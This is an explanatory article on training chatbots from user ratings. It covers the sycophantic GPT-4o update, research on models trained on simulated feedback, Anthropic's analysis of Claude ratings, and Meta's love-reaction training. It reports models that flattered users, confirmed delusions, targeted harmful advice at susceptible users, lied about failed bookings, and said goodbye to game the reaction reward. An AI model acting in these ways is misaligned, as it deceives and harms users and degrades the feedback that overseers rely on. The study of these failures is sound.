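Before a launch, OpenAI tests a model on fixed sets of prompts, checks its safety, has experts talk to it, and runs an A/B test on a small number of users. The April update generally did well on the fixed prompts, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it. Some of the experts said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable test results and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

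A New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), adds detail from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that engineers made many versions of the update and A/B tested the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety. The clear winner was a version staff called HH. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back the next day, but the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to prolong conversations and too lavish with praise.

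The accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the newspaper that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal test result, but then OpenAI had a more specific warning than its account suggests.

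### How approval can train flattery and then hide it

One user mockingly asked the new version of ChatGPT whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and it answered that the idea had potential. Suppose that during training the model writes two answers to this question, a frank one that says few people would pay for soggy cereal and a flattering one that praises the idea. If users tend to prefer praise, a training signal based on their thumbs ratings will be higher for the flattering answer. Whether training then favours flattery depends on the other signals and how much weight each one gets.

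In the invented example below, the frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on the thumbs signal, while the flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.8. Both score 0.7 on a third signal, which measures something unrelated, such as up-to-date information. The total is the weighted average of the three scores.

| Weights | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal only | 0.80 | 0.60 |
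| Main 70%, thumbs 30% | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Main 70%, third signal 30% | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Main 40%, thumbs 30%, third signal 30% | 0.68 | 0.69 |

If either signal is added alone, the frank answer still scores higher. If both are added, the flattering answer scores higher. The third signal is unrelated to flattery, but it reduces the weight of the signal that gave the frank answer a higher score. Training then gradually makes flattering answers more common over a huge number of prompts. This is one way that changes can pass separate tests but cause problems when combined, and OpenAI tests many adjustments separately before combining them.

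The A/B test should have caught the problem, but it also measured approval. OpenAI looks at thumbs ratings, users' choices between two answers, and how people use the product. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 3% of frank answers and 5% of flattering ones, and the update raises the share of flattering answers from 10% to 40%. The thumbs-up rate then rises from 3.2% to 3.8%, and the update looks like an improvement although its answers are no more accurate. A larger test would make the company more confident in this misleading result. To find the fault, OpenAI needed a measure that did not depend on whether the user was pleased, such as a judgment of the answer's honesty by a reviewer with no stake in it.

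It is unclear why the public disliked a model that the A/B testers had liked. OpenAI first blamed short-term feedback. Praise probably becomes tiresome with repetition, but people were complaining within two days. The test results were also averages, so a minority could have hated the update without changing them much. And the testers saw only their own conversations. A person told that her business plan is brilliant may believe it until she sees strangers get the same praise for bad plans. OpenAI has not published the size, length or detailed results of the test, so outsiders can't tell which of these mattered most.

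User feedback also helped OpenAI find the problem. The company says it monitored this feedback among other signals over the weekend, and by Sunday it had enough evidence to act. Posts with examples could reveal a pattern that a count of thumbs ratings had hidden.

### What OpenAI established and what it thought likely

OpenAI was careful about how it described the cause:

| Claim | How OpenAI puts it |
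|---|---|
| The update added a reward signal from thumbs | As a fact |
| The A/B test looked favourable, and no release test tracked sycophancy | As a fact |
| Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check | "We believe" |
| Thumbs data amplified the shift | "Likely" |
| Memory makes sycophancy worse | In some cases, with no evidence of a broad effect |

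OpenAI could have measured how much of the sycophancy depended on the thumbs signal by running an ablation, in this case retraining the model without that signal and comparing the results. It has published no such experiment. Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite about the cause. They report that teams examined what went into HH and found that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Their article does not explain how the teams reached this conclusion.

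The thumbs signal is unlikely to be the whole explanation. OpenAI restored a version from late March, known internally as GG, which it described as more balanced. But Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. In March, he and other leaders also received a wave of puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. If the extra signal arrived only with HH, the version OpenAI withdrew, something else had already made GG sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding.

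OpenAI later traced a less serious fault more precisely. Its models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins far too often, especially to users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* reports that OpenAI compared training answers with and without these words and found that one reward signal gave higher scores to those with them. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the company removed that signal and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it also mentioned the creatures too often.

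Flattery is harder to count than mentions of goblins, but OpenAI could make a similar comparison for thumbs ratings. It could take pairs of answers that differ only in a sentence of unearned praise and check which one gets the higher score from the thumbs signal. That would show whether the signal rewarded flattery, but OpenAI would still need an ablation to show how much the signal changed the model.

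### Does a thumbs-down mean that something went wrong?

When OpenAI explained the failure, it still described thumbs ratings as often useful, because "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". It gave no figure for how often this is true. In the BlenderBot 3 data, about half of the thumbs-down ratings were on messages that crowdworkers also judged bad. ChatGPT's figure could be much higher or lower. "Something went wrong" is also a looser standard than model failure, since a user might say it about a correct refusal they disliked.

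OpenAI's claim is consistent with what happened. Even if every thumbs-down pointed to a real fault, the company would still miss the flattery, because a user who enjoys being called a genius will not press thumbs-down. Flattering answers instead get a thumbs-up or no rating.

OpenAI's claim supports reading thumbs-down answers more than it supports training on them. Suppose that of 1,000 thumbs-down ratings, 800 mark factual errors and 200 mark frank answers that users didn't want to hear. An investigator who reads the answers will find 800 errors. Training a model to avoid thumbs-down may do little to correct errors where the model lacks the right information, but it can easily make the model less frank. The 200 misleading ratings could therefore change its behaviour more than the 800 accurate ones. The claim also doesn't cover thumbs-up ratings, which the new signal used as well.

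### Simulated users who rewarded harmful answers

Five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues had tested the possible effects of such training under more extreme conditions (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). Meta and the coding company Cursor have also trained products on users' reactions.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. Language models played the users and rated its answers. After each round, the researchers labelled the highest-rated conversations thumbs-up and the lowest-rated thumbs-down, trained the model on these labels, and repeated the process with the new version. The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, needs only a good or bad label for each answer, so it suits thumbs ratings better than methods that require users to choose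 between two answers.

| Setting | What raised the simulated user's rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing about an error in the booking tool | To claim that the booking had worked, or to discourage the trip |
| Advice on a risky act | A pleasant experience after going ahead | To leave out the risks |
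| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The model learned these behaviours within a few rounds. That is not very surprising, because every simulated user in this part of the experiment could be won over by harmful answers, and the researchers had chosen settings where they expected problems.

In the therapy setting, the researchers made only 2% of users susceptible, while the rest gave higher ratings to sensible advice. A model that encouraged everybody's harmful wishes would lose far more approval than it gained. But the model received a short description of each user, and it could get the highest rating from both groups by telling them apart. It learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the susceptible 2% and to give the others appropriate advice. The descriptions made this easier by implying that susceptible users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot,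 but the researchers report the same result without this hint.

They then tried to prevent the harm. Mixing in standard safety data did little, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking setting, the trained model stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to discourage users from booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

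Despite their harmful behaviour, the trained models often scored no worse than the original on standard public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, and when only 2% of users were susceptible, the difference disappeared altogether. Adding safety data improved the scores but did not remove the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. When the researchers had one model write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as for the user's own good.

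No real people took part. Williams and colleagues say that repeatedly deploying such models to collect ratings would be very costly and might be unethical. They found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, so the result is not limited to a single small model. It still assumes that some real users reward harmful answers. Real users' thumbs-up ratings of Claude conversations that may distort their judgement provide a more direct test of that assumption.

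The GPT-4o update is the closest thing to a public trial of training on thumbs ratings, but it combined several changes, and its flattery was common enough for people to notice at once. If a model flattered only 2% of its users, the other 98% would have no flattery to complain about. A random sample of 300 conversations would include about six with susceptible users, and some of those would never touch on a subject that prompted the flattery.

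The people at greatest risk may be an even smaller group. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. An A/B test with 100,000 users would include about 70 of them, too few to have much effect on an average rating. The newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases don't measure the harm HH did, because OpenAI withdrew it within days and some involved other versions.

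### How OpenAI's tests and use of ratings have changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also promised to treat problems of personality and honesty as reasons to block a launch even when the A/B results looked good, but it did not promise to stop training on thumbs ratings.

GPT-5 was the first big test of these changes. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal in training to discourage flattery. On a fixed set of prompts, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model 0.052, where lower is better. OpenAI also measured sycophancy during early A/B tests, which it had not done in April. In a random sample of answers, sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among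 paying users.

These are OpenAI's preliminary figures, and they compare GPT-5 with the latest GPT-4o, not with HH. The document doesn't say whether the same method scored answers in both training and testing. If it did, part of the improvement could come from GPT-5 learning what that method fails to detect. There is also some outside evidence of improvement, as psychiatrists at Stanford and the non-profit Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems.

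In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* added tests, including one for emotional reliance on the chatbot. The reliance test matters because a user can become dependent even on answers that contain no flattery.

OpenAI still learns from users' preferences. The component that chooses which GPT-5 model answers a question trains on how often users prefer each response, when they switch models, and measured correctness. OpenAI does not appear to have published how much weight thumbs ratings now have in training the models themselves.

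The commercial pressure also remains. Some users complained that GPT-5, which OpenAI had measured as less sycophantic, was cold and that they felt they had lost a friend. In October, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Two months later, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reported that Altman was putting ChatGPT's mass popularity ahead of more speculative projects.

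Many people remained loyal to GPT-4o. OpenAI had planned to withdraw it when GPT-5 came out, but kept it for paying customers after they protested. Users protested again when OpenAI moved to retire the model in February 2026, and the host of a podcast featuring Altman said that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat, according to Fortune (2026). An A/B test that measured approval would have counted this loyalty in GPT-4o's favour, whether users valued its help or its flattery.

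## Thumbs-up ratings on Claude conversations that distort users' judgement

Williams and colleagues had to assume that some real users reward answers that harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied a closely related question. They used Anthropic's large collection of thumbs ratings from Claude users to test whether people approve of conversations that could give them false beliefs, or lead them to judge and act against their own values. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and Sharma had also led the 2023 study of sycophancy in people's choices between answers.

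### Three kinds of distortion

A chat log rarely shows what a person truly values or what they did after closing the window. The researchers therefore measured mostly what they call disempowerment potential, meaning that a conversation could distort the user's judgement, whether or not it did. They defined three kinds:

- *Reality distortion potential.* The conversation could give the user false beliefs. Some users took technical glitches and coincidences as signs that relatives or government agencies were watching them, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN".
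- *Value judgement distortion potential.* The user hands moral judgements over to the chatbot. Some users asked who was in the wrong in their relationship, and Claude called their partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told them to leave, without asking what they themselves wanted from a partner.
- *Action distortion potential.* The user hands over personal decisions. Some users asked what to text somebody they were dating, and Claude wrote whole messages, complete with emojis and instructions to wait three or four hours, which the users appeared to send unchanged.

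To protect users' privacy, these examples come from summaries a language model wrote of groups of similar conversations. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion. For beliefs, leaving a mistaken statistic uncorrected is mild, supporting a questionable belief is moderate, and confirming a delusion is severe.

Only the first kind comes close to model failure. A chatbot that confirms a delusion has given a wrong answer, but a text message it writes on request may be a good one. The researchers compare this with a doctor's control over prescriptions, which creates the same potential even if the doctor treats every patient well.

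### Ordinary conversations and rated ones

The study uses two samples, and only the second includes users' ratings:

| | Ordinary conversations | Rated conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,499,397 | 563,612 |
| Period | 12 to 19 December 2025 | October 2024 to November 2025 |
| Selection | Random sample of consumer use | About 43,000 for each full month, all with a thumb |
| What it can show | How common the distortions are | Whether users who rate approve of them |

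In the ordinary sample, severe reality distortion potential was the most common severe kind, at 0.076%, or about one conversation in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in under 1% of those about software.

The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, and found that users had adopted a false belief in 0.048% of ordinary conversations and had acted against their values in 0.018%. Both figures are probably too low, because people rarely return to a chat to report how things turned out.

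To check the ratings from Opus, one person labelled 50 conversations on the three kinds of potential and on four risk factors, such as the user's vulnerability. Opus chose the same level as that person 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. An error of one level can matter, because the comparison of thumbs ratings includes conversations rated moderate but not those rated mild. Random mistakes at that boundary would tend to hide a difference in approval, but mistakes that depend on the user's mood could create one.

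### What the thumbs showed

Users gave a thumbs-up in 79.8% of all rated conversations. The share was higher in conversations with moderate or severe potential of each of the three kinds. The same pattern appeared in every subject area, so it does not arise just because, for example, programmers rate more harshly than people asking about relationships.

Suppose that 800 of 1,000 rated conversations have a thumbs-up and 200 a thumbs-down, and that 50 of the 1,000 could distort the user's judgement. If 45 of those 50 have a thumbs-up, they make up 5.6% of the thumbs-up conversations, while the other five make up 2.5% of the thumbs-down ones. A reviewer who read only thumbs-down conversations would find such cases less than half as often as one who read only thumbs-up conversations.

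Among conversations with signs of actual harm, approval was again above the baseline when users had adopted false beliefs. These users wrote things like "you've opened my eyes". Approval was well below the baseline when users had acted or made moral judgements against their own values, and they often expressed regret. They had typically sent a message that Claude drafted, and wrote "it wasn't me" or "I regretted it instantly" when it went badly.

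The likely explanation is that people can only object to harm they know about. A man whom Claude has wrongly persuaded that his neighbours are spying on him thinks he has learned something, so a thumbs-up is the natural response. A woman who sends a message Claude wrote and gets an angry reply finds out within minutes that something went wrong. Even among users who ended relationships or lost money because of such false beliefs, most still expressed belief rather than regret.

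But part of this contrast comes from how the researchers labelled the conversations. They detected adopted beliefs partly from grateful remarks, and harmful actions partly from expressions of regret, so they were bound to find happier users in the first group. The evidence on moral judgements is especially weak, because the researchers found no true examples to test that classifier on, and it detected no cases in the 1.5 million ordinary conversations.

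The main result may have a milder form of the same problem. Before Opus assessed any conversations, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out about 78% of the rated ones as irrelevant. Its instructions were to keep conversations in which the user showed too much gratitude or never pushed back. Such users are more likely than most to give a thumbs-up, whatever the quality of the answers. Haiku also considered many other signs, so this probably doesn't explain all of the extra approval, but it could explain some of it.

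Timing could also explain some of the higher approval of distorting conversations. The share of thumbs-up ratings rose from 73% in December 2024 to 84% in late 2025, and distortions became more common over the same period, especially after May 2025. Distorting conversations therefore came disproportionately from months when users gave a higher share of thumbs-up overall. Even if they had all come from the month with the highest share, timing would add only about four percentage points. Sharma and colleagues checked the pattern by subject but do not report checking it by month.

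The researchers acknowledge further limits. People who rate conversations are not typical users. The analysis treats a thumbs-up as applying to the whole conversation, but users click it beside a particular answer, so someone who spends an hour asking Claude about her ex-husband may be rating only the last message. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer, and they might have liked it even better.

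The paper also reports that subjects such as mental health had more distortion in the months when they were more popular, with a correlation of 0.92. This adds little, because both figures rose during the year, and any two things that rise together will correlate even if neither affects the other.

### A test of a preference model

Companies often train chatbots with a preference model, a reward model that learns from people's choices between answers. Sharma and colleagues tested whether a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers would reward the same distortions that users do.

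The researchers had Opus write 3,600 conversations, each ending in a message that invited a distorting answer, such as a claim to confirm or a request to be told what to do. They kept the 360 most likely to get such an answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each, and Opus judged which of these supported the distortion. The researchers then picked the answer that the preference model scored highest, first from a few candidates and then from more. As the number of candidates grew, the share of distorting answers among those picked would rise if the preference model rewarded distortion and fall if it discouraged it.

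The share of distorting answers hardly changed. The researchers compared this result with two artificial preference models, one that always chose a distorting answer if there was one and one that always avoided them, which showed that the share could have risen or fallen. Anthropic's preference model therefore favoured distortion less than users' thumbs-up ratings would suggest, but it did not protect against it either.

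The answers classed as distorting in this test were often mild. In one example, someone who had not eaten by 1 pm was struggling with a report and asked the chatbot to "just decide for me". One answer told the user to eat, rest for ten minutes and then work for 45. The other gave much the same advice, but added that the user knew best and asked what sounded more doable. The preference model scored the first answer 0.838 and the second −0.139, and Opus classed the first as supporting distortion. Many people would call the first answer better. The researchers admit that Opus sometimes classed identical advice differently because of a phrase like "you know best", so the test is better evidence about bossy answers than about dangerous ones.

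### Experiments that compare answers

Controlled experiments can supply the alternative answer that the Claude ratings lack. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 2,405 American adults. The paper first circulated in October 2025, and the final version appeared in *Science* in March 2026.

They first measured how often 11 chatbot models side with people who are in the wrong, using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was to blame. Readers had blamed the writer in every post, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average. The Decoder describes one such case, in which the writer had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply explained that visitors to such parks should take their rubbish home,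 while GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable".

In the first two experiments, participants imagined being the writer of one of four such posts and read an answer that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight exchanges with a chatbot that did one or the other. They then rated themselves and the answer on seven-point scales. The table gives the estimated effect of having the answer take their side:

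| Rating | Imagined conflict, tone also varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, stated source also varied (801 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| I would apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| The answer was good | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| I trust the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| I would ask it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

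Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. Among those who had received an answer that criticised them, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received one that took their side. This is the experiments' closest measure of behaviour, since the other results are feelings and stated intentions.

In the first two experiments, participants rated the supportive answers higher even though these contradicted the Reddit readers' verdict and were, by that standard, failures. The third experiment is more realistic but less conclusive about whether people rate failures highly, because nobody else had judged the participants' conflicts, and some participants may have been in the right.

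However, the chatbot always either supported people or criticised them. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because participants often took neutral answers as support. The higher ratings could therefore reflect a dislike of criticism as much as a liking for flattery, and the drop in apologies could mean that criticism made people unusually contrite.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral chatbot that offered several perspectives without taking sides. In one of its five experiments, 500 people tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without knowing which was which, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. In another, 1,364 people were assigned to one of these chatbots or to none for three weeks. Those with the flattering chatbot found their conversations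 more helpful and felt more understood than those with the neutral one. So people seem to like flattery itself, not only because it spares them criticism.

The harm was harder to find when the comparison was a neutral chatbot. After three weeks, users of the flattering chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than users of the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they spent as much time with other people and were no less humble about their own opinions. In another experiment with 1,099 people, a single flattering conversation about a conflict did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's point of view less. Ibrahim and colleagues measured different things from Cheng and colleagues, so both results can be right. Together they suggest that flattery distorts people's judgement much less when compared with an even-handed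 answer than with one that criticises the user.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes earlier research in which agreeable chatbots left people with more extreme opinions and a higher view of their own intelligence, even though people rated the chatbots' answers as better. But Ibrahim and colleagues found no rise in how people rated themselves against the average person.

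Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of the same model, GPT-5.4-mini. One had instructions to put accuracy first, one had no special instructions, and two had instructions to be mildly or extremely agreeable. The researchers first tested how often each version still had the right answer after a simulated user had repeatedly argued for a wrong one. Then 200 people discussed topics such as a four-day working week with one of the versions and rated it out of five:

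| Version | Right answers under pressure | How users rated it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | Less respectful and less satisfying than the other three |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | Highest average satisfaction and trust |
| Mildly agreeable | 44.7% | No clear difference from the ordinary version |
| Extremely agreeable | 8.7% | No clear difference from the ordinary version |

Extra flattery thus did not increase approval, which is some reassurance to anyone who fears that companies will make chatbots ever more flattering to please users. The ordinary version was already very agreeable, however, so there may have been little approval left to gain. The lower half of the table is more troubling for a company that relies on ratings, because users' ratings did not clearly differ between a version that kept the right answer 60% of the time and one that did so 9% of the time.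 The participants did not see the test questions, so they, like most people who rate chatbot responses, were not knowingly choosing errors.

The four versions changed people's opinions about equally often, but people who talked to the accurate version became less confident in 14% of discussions, compared with 4% for the ordinary version. Losing some confidence in a weak argument can be a benefit, but people may not see it that way when asked for a rating.

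### Whether users are right to value warmth

Some of this approval may be deserved. A woman whose dog has died may want comfort more than an assessment of whether she should have called the vet sooner. If the chatbot comforts her, her thumbs-up is accurate. People who preferred flattering chatbots in experiments also seem to have known what they were getting. In the experiment where people chose between three chatbots, those who picked the flattering one tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, while those who picked the challenging one more often praised its objective advice. In another of the experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues, people rated a flattering chatbot well above a neutral one for emotional support but no higher for practical advice.

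In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants often described a chatbot that took their side in a conflict as "objective", "fair" or "honest". A user who mistakes such support for an impartial judgement comes away with a false belief about the conflict, even if the conversation was pleasant.

The effect of warmth can also be separated from the effect of agreement. In their first experiment, Cheng and colleagues gave half of the answers a warm, human-like tone and half a neutral, machine-like one, independently of whose side the answer took. The side an answer took affected how good people found it, whether they would return and how right they felt, while tone had no clear effect on any of the three. A chatbot that kindly tells someone he owes his sister an apology may still be rated lower than one that takes his side. Naveed and Fain could not separate the two effects, because their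 accurate version may also have sounded colder.

Making users more suspicious does not solve the problem either. When Cheng and colleagues told participants that an answer came from an AI rather than a person, they trusted it less and rated it lower, but it influenced their judgement just as much. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested three kinds of label and reached a similar result. A company that added such a label might see fewer thumbs-up on flattering answers and wrongly conclude that it had reduced the harm.

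### When a thumbs-down points to a sound answer

When a chatbot flatters users, a thumbs-up can be evidence of a failure and a thumbs-down evidence of a sound answer. Suppose a chatbot answers a million questions about family conflicts, and 10% of the answers are failures of a kind users enjoy, such as telling a man that his sister is toxic because she forgot his birthday. Users give a thumbs-down to 0.1% of these failures and 0.5% of the sound answers, some of which tell them things they don't want to hear. They give a thumbs-up to 4% of the failures and 2% of the sound answers.

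| Invented example | Thumbs-down | Thumbs-up | No rating | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyed failures | 100 | 4,000 | 95,900 | 100,000 |
| Sound answers | 4,500 | 18,000 | 877,500 | 900,000 |
| Share that are failures | 2.2% | 18% | 9.9% | 10% |

By Bayes' rule, a thumbs-down lowers the chance of failure from 10% to 2.2%, and a thumbs-up raises it to 18%. A reviewer would find about 22 failures in 1,000 answers with a thumbs-down, about 100 in 1,000 answers chosen at random, and about 182 in 1,000 answers with a thumbs-up.

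In this example, 98% of the ratings on failures are thumbs-up, compared with 80% on sound answers. The Claude data have the same pattern, but they do not show that failure is less common among answers with a thumbs-down than among all answers. Suppose instead that users gave a thumbs-down to 1% of the failures and a thumbs-up to 8%, because they had strong feelings about these conversations. Approval would still be higher for failures than for sound answers, at 89%, but failures would make up 18% of the answers with a thumbs-down and 31% of those with a thumbs-up, both above the rate among all answers. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to know how often users leave each kind of answer unrated, but Anthropic's second sample contains only rated conversations.

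A company could easily overlook the reversal, because users don't enjoy most failures. In the first invented example in this reference, users gave a thumbs-down to 3% of failures, and 40% of thumbs-down marked real failures. If users had enjoyed one failure in ten, and had given those a thumbs-down only 0.1% of the time, that 40% would have fallen only to 38%. Reviewers checking the answers with a thumbs-down would have found them about as useful as before. But those 7,210 answers would have included only ten of the 10,000 enjoyed failures that users had received.

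## Meta's love reaction and Cursor's coding agent

The study of Claude ratings examined past conversations. Meta and the coding company Cursor instead trained models on users' reactions and published what the models learned. Such training makes a model do more of whatever earns the reaction, so the results can show what the reaction measures besides quality.

### Why Meta chose hearts

People who use the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a message to add a heart, which Meta calls a love reaction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* describes how, in 2025, Meta's researchers trained a model to get more love reactions. They wanted a signal that was easy to interpret, common enough to learn from and linked to lasting satisfaction. Only about 0.1% of messages get a heart, but Meta has enough users for the researchers to collect 100,000 examples.

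To see whether reactions were linked to satisfaction, the researchers checked which new users were still active in their second week. Users whose share of hearts on their first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying. The same increase in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and the same increase in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. The researchers controlled for how much people used the chatbot on the first day. But people who already like chatbots may both send more hearts and come back more often, so these results don't show that earning hearts makes users stay.

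The researchers then trained a reward model to predict the chance that a message would get a heart. They trained it on a million examples, each with up to ten earlier turns of the conversation. They raised the share of examples with a heart to 10%, because otherwise almost all would have been negative. Any message without a heart counted as negative, so a correct answer that nobody reacted to got the same label as a false one.

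The reward model predicted hearts well. Given one message with a heart and one without, it scored the first higher about 85% of the time. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts during A/B tests. But it was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to correct refusals. Filtering the training data barely helped with refusals, so the researchers relied on a separate safety reward to preserve the correct ones.

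### What more hearts cost

Meta trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight on the love reward. The other two rewards came from models trained on expert annotators' judgements of helpfulness and safety. For each prompt, the chatbot wrote four answers, and training pushed it towards the one with the highest score. Each version then received at least a million prompts from real users in an A/B test.

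| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on helpfulness | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Weight on safety | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Weight on love | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million messages | about 1,000 | about 1,100 | about 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

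Only the love reward changed between versions, so the differences in results are good evidence of its effect. Hearts rose by 9.7% with the moderate version and 28% with the aggressive one. The smaller gain is doubtful because its margin of error runs from 7 to 187 extra hearts per million. Even that range is probably too narrow, since the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one enthusiastic user can send many hearts. OpenAI has published no comparison of this kind for the GPT-4o update.

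The researchers claim that the gains came while maintaining helpfulness and safety, but the helpfulness score fell by 4% and 16% in their own figures. Those percentages are hard to interpret because the zero point of such a score is arbitrary. The Bradley–Terry formula gives a better idea of how much helpfulness was lost. If the scores are on their original scale, the gap of 0.25 between the baseline and the aggressive version is a modest loss, meaning that an annotator would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time.

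Answers also became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

### Hearts that mark the end of a chat

Goodbyes increased because users often send a heart to close a conversation. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The trained chatbot said goodbye even when users weren't ending the conversation. In one example, a user greeted it and it replied that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. In another, a user typed gibberish several times and the aggressive version said goodbye every time.

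Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. BlenderBot had asked more questions when Meta trained it to get replies, because users tend to reply to questions, whereas they tend to give hearts to farewells. Neither change depends on whether the user needed a question or a farewell.

The goodbyes probably earned few of the extra hearts. In the aggressive version, an additional 2% or so of messages contained "bye". If those messages were twice as likely as others to get a heart, they would account for only about 2 points of the 28% gain. Most of the rest presumably came from the warmer tone. The goodbyes matter more as a visible sign that the model was rewarded for something other than good answers. The warmer tone could be a similar side effect, but it is much harder to recognise as one.

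The problem begins with the labels, because a message is labeled positive only if the user reacts to it with a heart. Suppose a man asks for help with a fish stew, and the chatbot suggests a substitute for saffron that works well. He thanks it, it replies "Enjoy your meal, bye!", and he reacts to that message with a heart. The farewell counts as positive and the saffron advice as negative, even though his heart may express gratitude for the whole conversation or may just be his way of saying goodbye.

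The researchers tested whether a reward model can learn from reactions to single answers instead of comparisons between two answers to the same prompt. They took a public set of comparisons, kept one answer from each pair at random, and labelled it good if people had preferred it and bad if they hadn't. A model trained on these labels was only 3% less accurate than one trained on the full pairs. However, this test could not detect the problem with farewells, because each label still came from comparing two answers at the same point in a conversation. An answer was therefore no more likely to be labelled good if it appeared when people tend to be grateful.

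They propose rewarding love only when the helpfulness score is also high. In the experiment, each reward had its own set of prompts, so an unnecessary farewell in response to a love prompt could score well without being helpful. Suppose "Hello! What can I do for you?" scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.3 for love, while "Hello! It was nice chatting with you" scores 0.2 and 0.6. The second answer would win if only love counted, but a minimum helpfulness score of 0.5 would rule it out. If the user had just written "Thanks, that's all", a farewell could be helpful and still earn the reward.

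The researchers left this remedy for future work and favoured the moderate weight in the meantime. They reported no visible cheating in that version, although its goodbyes had nearly tripled. The remedy would work only for faults that the helpfulness model detects, so a warm answer with an invented date could still pass if that model missed the error.

A later Meta project gave users' reactions a smaller role. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for the characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained models to predict hearts, thumbs, written feedback and whether the user wrote again within ten minutes, but used only the predictions of thumbs-up and further messages, and only to select training examples. The main reward came from trained annotators because user signals remained noisy even after extensive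 filtering.

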